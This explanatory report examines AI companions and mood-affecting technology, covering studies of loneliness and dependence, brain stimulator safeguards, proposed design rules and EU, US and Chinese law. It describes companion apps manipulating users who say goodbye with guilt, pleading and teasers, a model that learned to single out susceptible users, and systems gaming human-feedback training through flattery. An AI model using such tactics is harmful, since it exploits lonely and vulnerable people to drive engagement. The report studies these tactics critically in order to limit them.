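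Together, five of the apps answered 37.4% of the farewells with emotional pressure, with rates ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. Some replies complained that the user was leaving too soon, and others said that the companion would suffer alone. The sixth app, Flourish, which its makers designed for mental wellness, never did this, so a companion can work without such tactics. The audit doesn't show where the replies came from. Designers may have asked for them, or the models may have learned them from engagement data or romantic fiction.

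To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person received one of six replies and could leave or keep chatting.

| Reply to the farewell | Extra time | Extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| A polite goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" and a plea to stay | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
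| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| A demand for an answer first | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| The companion "grabs" the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| A hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

The hint produced more than 14 times as many messages as the polite goodbye. Curiosity accounted for much of its effect, and anger helped explain why people wrote back to the other replies. Enjoyment explained none of the increase. Of 250 people who kept writing, three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and many stayed polite even to the companion that had grabbed their arm. All of these messages would have raised the score of a system rated on message count. But in a final experiment, the same tactics made people more likely to say they would give up the app, so a company planning for the long term might avoid them.

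Guilt had no measurable effect on people who had known the companion for 15 minutes, but it may matter more in a long relationship. In interviews for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users said that their companions often expressed needs of their own, and that this made them feel responsible for the companions' wellbeing. One user's companion constantly asked her to reassure him that she loved him.

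People can suffer when a company changes their companion, too. *Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) studied people in relationships with general chatbots such as ChatGPT, using 41,867 Reddit posts and comments, 43 survey responses and 13 interviews. Participants found model updates and new restrictions more disruptive than the opinions of friends or the public. Some rewrote their instructions to recover the old personality or moved the companion to another company's model. Like Denys's patient, these users depend on settings that someone else controls. Withdrawing a harmful model may therefore also harm some of the people attached to it.

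### Trials of loneliness and wellbeing

De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier work in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness, mainly because people felt heard. Longer trials have had less encouraging results.

Researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on average, participants became slightly less lonely but also socialized slightly less. Everyone in the trial used the chatbot, so the season or the holidays could have caused both changes.

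The team had randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice. After adjusting for time spent with the chatbot, the voice groups ended up less lonely and less dependent on it than the text group. But people used the expressive voice for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text, and the adjustment may hide any harm the voice did by increasing use.

People who used the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier at the end of the study, saw less of other people and were more dependent on the chatbot. The researchers did not assign the amount of use, so loneliness may have led to heavier use as much as the reverse. Even the heaviest user averaged only 28 minutes a day.

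In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, some for two weeks and the rest for one day, and used software to block more than thirty assistants. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations and met more people in person. The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after they could use AI again. Their mood and general wellbeing did not improve significantly.

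Most of these people had used AI for practical tasks, so attachment to a companion is an unlikely explanation. Some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues the questions they would normally have asked a chatbot. Participants knew they had given up AI and may have expected to feel less lonely, but expectation alone would probably have improved their reported moods too. The effect is small, similar in size to the effect of leaving Facebook on mood, and it applies to people who were willing to stop using AI for $40 a week.

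The longest study of companion apps is observational. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who were still heavily engaged with their chatbots spent less time with others in person and reported slightly lower wellbeing. The researchers think the chatbots displaced human company. But they measured engagement, human contact and wellbeing in the same follow-up survey, so people may have lost friends during the year and then turned to the app.

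*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports a smaller randomized trial that found no harm. In it, 183 people either chatted with a companion every day for 21 days or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or on relationships with other people, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming.

Using a chatbot may change what people want. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports experiments in which people who had shared their emotions with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. Such a change would raise a company's engagement figures, although a good first experience is also a sensible reason to come back. The researchers asked about the next choice straight after the conversation, so the preference may not have lasted.

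### Who seems most at risk

Most people use chatbots for practical purposes, and a small minority account for much of the emotional use. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) used software to classify over 3 million conversations and surveyed more than 4,000 users. Signs of emotional attachment were concentrated among a few people, and very heavy users reported more dependence.

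Fang and colleagues found that people who formed strong attachments to others, or who avoided their own emotions, tended to be lonelier after the four weeks. Those who had used companion apps before, trusted the chatbot more or saw it as a friend tended to become more dependent on it. These exploratory analyses tested many traits at once, so some of the links may be due to chance. Some may also run the other way, since a person who depends on a chatbot has reason to trust it.

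Even the link with heavy use is uncertain. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, people who used AI for more hours a day did not benefit more from giving it up, but people with older ChatGPT accounts did. The best causal evidence on risk comes from Kirk and colleagues, who randomly assigned the kind of conversation people had. This evidence points to warm chatbots that people use to discuss their feelings.

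People who already have a problem describe something closer to compulsion. *Frictionless Love* (2026) reports that companions gave users support and intimacy, but that some users showed signs of behavioural addiction and their relationships with other people suffered. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) found that people tended to use a chatbot for a wider range of things, with no sign that they needed more and more time with it to get the same effect. These accounts show that serious problems occur, but not how common they are.

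The most important gap in the evidence may concern young people. Zhang and colleagues cite a national survey in which about three quarters of American teenagers had used an AI companion. Several families have sued chatbot companies after the death of a child. But Kirk and colleagues recruited only adults, and the average age in the MIT and OpenAI trial was almost 40.

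## Limits on systems that act on mood: device practice, AI design and law

Only a clinician can change a patient's brain stimulator beyond set limits, whereas a company can change how a chatbot treats millions of people overnight. Doctors developed these limits mainly while treating movement disorders, without artificial happiness in mind, but several would also make sense for software that affects mood.

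### Who can change the current

Medtronic's *DBS patient programmer*, written for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, says they have only "some control" over the stimulator. Boston Scientific's *Physician Manual* tells the physician to set and check the lowest and highest amplitude that the patient's remote control allows. The upper limit, which patients need a clinician to exceed, protects those who might increase the stimulation for the feeling it produces, as Portenoy's patient did. Patients can still switch the stimulator off without anyone's permission, and Medtronic advises them to do so before calling the doctor if the current becomes painful.

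The manual also recommends a maximum charge density, which is the charge in each pulse spread over the surface of the contact:

charge density = current × pulse width ÷ contact area

The maximum charge density is 30 microcoulombs per square centimetre. With 60-microsecond pulses and a typical contact of 0.06 square centimetres, reaching this limit would take 30 milliamperes, several times the current patients normally receive. The limit protects brain tissue but does not prevent hypomania, which can appear at a small fraction of that current, so the doctor has to find a separate limit for each patient's mood. The programming software warns clinicians who exceed the tissue limit but lets them continue.

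Some clinicians can now change stimulation settings over the internet. Fleeting and colleagues describe a randomized trial in Parkinson's disease in which patients with remote programming improved about 15 days sooner than patients who went to the clinic, with no increase in adverse events. But a remote clinician may not hear from the relative who would have driven the patient to the appointment.

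That relative matters because patients are poor at reporting their own hypomania. Medtronic asks patients to attend regular check-ups, where the clinician adjusts the stimulation to their symptoms, and to call about unexpected changes in between, but someone who feels wonderful has little reason to call. In *The Clinical and Ethical Practice of Neuromodulation*, Christen and Müller (2017) summarize an argument that hypomania and reckless behaviour are an integral part of DBS for Parkinson's disease. Leentjens's patient entered hospital with mania three years after his operation, so a few months of follow-up is not enough.

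Check-ups also protect against reacting too soon. Christen and Müller describe research on depressed patients who had some early changes in mood, then got worse for a time before their improvement became stable. A clinician or self-adjusting device that raised the current at every dip in mood could overshoot.

### When a trial ends or a maker fails

A patient who benefits from an experimental stimulator may later lose the support needed to keep it working. Fleeting and colleagues explain that insurers can refuse to pay for maintenance because the device is still experimental, and that the manufacturer may stop making compatible parts or software, or go out of business. If the battery then runs down, the patient may be unable to get or afford a new one, and the illness is likely to return. They call this a "deprivation harm". The harm can be large because DBS can help for years. They cite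 a pooled analysis of 172 patients with electrodes at Mayberg's target, whose depression remained better over five years.

The law is unsettled on whether anyone is responsible, and a court would have to decide whether the people who ran the trial had a duty to maintain the device afterwards. In a nationally representative survey, 77% of respondents disagreed with leaving participants solely responsible, but that result doesn't establish who should pay instead. Researchers could set money aside for replacements before the first operation, but this would make trials more expensive and some would never start, which would also leave patients without treatment.

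Software companies abandon people too, and some users of AI companions are distressed when a model changes or disappears. A company could give notice, keep the old version running for a few months and let people take their conversations with them. But this would also keep a harmful version available for longer, and OpenAI was right to withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o within days.

### Design rules for software

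Most software that affects mood is used without a clinician, so its designers would have to build similar limits into how they measure, train and release it. The evidence for the rules below is indirect, because it comes from experiments on what people like and do rather than from trials that compare products with and without each rule.

The easiest rule to apply is to measure enjoyment and return visits separately. Suppose a new feature raises daily visits by 5%. If people also say they enjoy the product more, the feature is probably an improvement, but if they say they enjoy it less, it has probably just made the product harder to stop using. The evidence for this rule is good, since almost a quarter of the people in Kirk and colleagues' chatbot trial came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. But surveys interrupt people, and those who answer may not be typical. The rule could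 also count against products that people need but don't enjoy, such as an app that reminds them to take their tablets.

Companies could also copy the follow-up appointment by asking for ratings after a delay or a break. For example, someone whom a chatbot encouraged to quit their job could rate the advice a month later. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the lift in mood from warm chatbots faded over time, which early ratings would not have shown.

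If ratings are delayed, fewer people will answer, those who do will have forgotten details, and the company will improve its product more slowly. The delay can also be the wrong length, as it would be if a doctor judged DBS during the temporary dip. A system trained on delayed ratings also has more time to raise them by changing the person. Delayed ratings may therefore be safer as a check on a finished system than as a training signal.

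The third rule is to ask for the user's approval both during use and away from it, much as doctors can ask a patient with the current on and off. A companion app might ask between conversations whether the user wants late-night messages, and send them only if the user also agrees during a conversation. The two answers can differ widely, as they did for most people offered time limits in the phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues.

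This rule is paternalistic when it overrides what an adult wants now. Someone who declines late-night messages on Sunday out of embarrassment may badly need one on Wednesday. A milder version would copy the patient's controller. A request for less would take effect at once, and only a request for more would wait for a second answer. That would still delay help for some people.

Designers could also cap the strength of emotional features, such as how often a companion claims to miss its user. The average user would lose little if the cap were set at about the moderate warmth that people liked best in the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

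A doctor sets a stimulation limit for one patient after testing, but an AI company would probably set the same limit for all its users, including isolated people who get real comfort from a very warm companion. Determined users may also get around the limit, as Portenoy's patient did with her stimulator. The limit would have to be built into the model, because users can often override written instructions.

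The most restrictive rule is to keep the user's mood and approval out of the training score. The strongest evidence for it is an experiment by Williams and colleagues, in which a model learned to single out susceptible users. But under this rule, an app for depression couldn't learn from whether its users feel better, which is the most direct evidence of what works. It would have to rely on therapists' judgments or clinical trials, and some people would wait longer for a better treatment.

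Companies can also easily break the rule by accident. Message counts and session lengths carry information about mood, so a model trained on them may still learn to flatter. If managers choose between two versions by asking which one users like more, they are optimizing for approval themselves, which is partly how OpenAI came to release its update. One compromise is to keep mood ratings out of training but have someone investigate if they move sharply in either direction, since even a sudden rise could be a sign of hypomania.

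### The European Union's bans

No law requires all of these precautions, but some laws overlap with them. The European Union's AI Act bans certain kinds of manipulation. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* divide the ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, supplies it for first use or uses it.
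2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These substantially reduce a person's ability to make an informed decision, so that the person does something they otherwise would not have done.
4. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A second ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Loneliness doesn't count as such a situation, but exploiting it can still fall under the first ban.

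The manipulation does not have to be intentional. According to the guidelines, a system may learn manipulative techniques because they "game" training on human feedback, which is close to what Williams and colleagues demonstrated. Another example in the guidelines is a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and may lead to suicidal behaviour. A company could not defend itself by saying that the model had learned to do this on its own, but it could argue that the manipulation was incidental and that it had taken appropriate precautions.

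The fourth condition excludes most measured effects. Under the guidelines, the significance of harm depends on how severe, lasting and reversible it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. A drop of a few hundredths of a standard deviation in average wellbeing would be hard to present as significant harm, although a few users may suffer much more than the average.

The Act also bans AI that infers people's emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 5*). An employer therefore can't use software to track which staff seem unhappy, but the same software may be legal in a shop or at home. The guidelines treat emotion recognition outside the ban as high-risk, so its maker has duties on risk management, data quality, transparency and human oversight. Those duties start later than the bans. The European Parliament's *AI Act*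 (2026) reports that in June Parliament approved measures to simplify compliance.

The two manipulation bans and the emotion recognition ban have applied since 2 February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce them since 2 August 2025. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's global annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, authorities had announced no enforcement by early 2026. The guidelines don't bind the courts, so the meaning of "significant harm" remains open.

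### Chatbots and addictive design

American states have written more specific rules, mostly for children. Twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026 (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*). All twelve require companies to tell users they are talking to an AI and to have a procedure for users who mention suicide. Ten have extra protections for minors, which generally include measures against manipulative engagement and emotional dependence. New York has since added protections for minors too.

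| Law | Starts |
|---|---|
| First companion laws in New York, California and Hawaii | Already in force |
| New York's ban on twelve "unsafe" features for under-18s | 1 January 2027 |
| California's Adam's Law | 1 January 2027, with most duties from 1 July |
| Laws in nine other states | During 2027 |

New York's new law forbids chatbots from pretending to be human or encouraging self-harm when they talk to children (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). Adam's Law comes closer to a cap on emotional features. It requires companies to turn off a chatbot's lasting memory of conversations and its push notifications for children by default, to assess risks before release, and to submit to independent audits (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*).

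California's earlier law requires companies to remind users they know are minors every three hours to take a break. Even the heaviest user in the MIT and OpenAI trial averaged far less than three hours a day, so a rule like this would apply only to extreme use.

China's approach also covers adults. In December 2025, its internet regulator published draft rules that would require providers of human-like AI to watch for emotional dependence and remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use. To watch for dependence, a company has to monitor how its users feel, and the same data could help it keep them talking.

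Governments are also acting against addictive design in general. California has banned addictive social media features for under-16s, and in October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). A leaked EU draft, not yet law, would blacklist ten manipulative design "traps", according to Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026).

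### Rules on brain data

UNESCO's member states adopted the first global standard on the ethics of neurotechnology in Samarkand in November 2025 (Debnath, 2026, *From Data Privacy To Mental Privacy*). The standard advises against non-medical use on children and calls for government regulation of products that may foster addiction. It is a recommendation, so it does not legally bind companies.

Binding rules in the United States mainly concern privacy. *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind* (Solove, 2026) finds that most of the recent state laws add neural data to an existing list of sensitive data, and argues that this isn't enough. One reason to agree is that a company could obtain valid consent to record someone's brain activity and then use the recording to keep that person hooked. At the federal level, the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, but only case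 by case. Antonopoulos explains in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that the commission has no authority over medical devices, which the Food and Drug Administration regulates.

### A headset that learns from ratings

Suppose a company sells adults a headset for relaxation. It records brain activity through the scalp, plays sounds and asks the wearer to rate their mood from 1 to 10. It learns which sounds that person rates highest. This is close to a brain stimulator that maximizes mood, except that it uses sound and requires no surgery.

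| Rule | Would it reach the headset? |
|---|---|
| EU bans on manipulation | Only if it distorted the wearer's behaviour and significant harm was likely |
| EU ban on inferring emotions | Only at work or in education, and not for medical or safety reasons |
| EU duties for high-risk AI | Probably, if it infers mood from brain activity, but not if it uses only typed ratings |
| US state laws on neural data | They cover the recordings in some states, but probably not the typed ratings |
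| US state laws on companion chatbots | No, unless it can hold a conversation |
| UNESCO's recommendation | Yes, but it isn't binding |

Small changes to the product would change which laws apply. Adding a friendly voice that kept track of the wearer's week could bring the headset under California's companion chatbot law, which covers only systems with an interface that uses ordinary language. If the headset sent current through the skull, the EU's Medical Device Regulation would cover it even if the company made no medical claims. If it used only sound, the company could avoid that regulation by marketing it as a way to feel calm rather than as a treatment for anxiety.

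The Commission's guidelines give the example of a headset game that secretly trains players' brains to reveal bank details. They also mention "dream-hacking", though Bird & Bird's *Neurotechnologies Under The AI Act* says there is no clear real-life scenario for it at present. Another example is background audio that alters mood by making people anxious. A headset that makes people feel too good doesn't fit any of these examples very well.

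The manipulation bans might apply if the headset made a wearer hypomanic and she spent her savings. An authority would still have to show that the headset had impaired her decisions and that the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm. None of the rules in the table clearly forbids a headset that an adult buys knowing what it does, even if she then wears it for three hours every evening, feels flat without it and sees less of her friends.

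The design rules would help her more, but the strictest one would end the product, because a headset that isn't allowed to learn from mood ratings can't do what the company sells it to do. The company could instead train the headset on ratings from the next morning and limit the length of each session. Suppose she rates her mood 10 while listening to one sound but 5 the next morning, and 8 and then 7 with another sound. The headset would learn to play the second. The company should also ask her occasionally, after she has gone a few days without the headset, whether she wants to keep using it. The limit would deny some wearers longer sessions that would have done them no harm.
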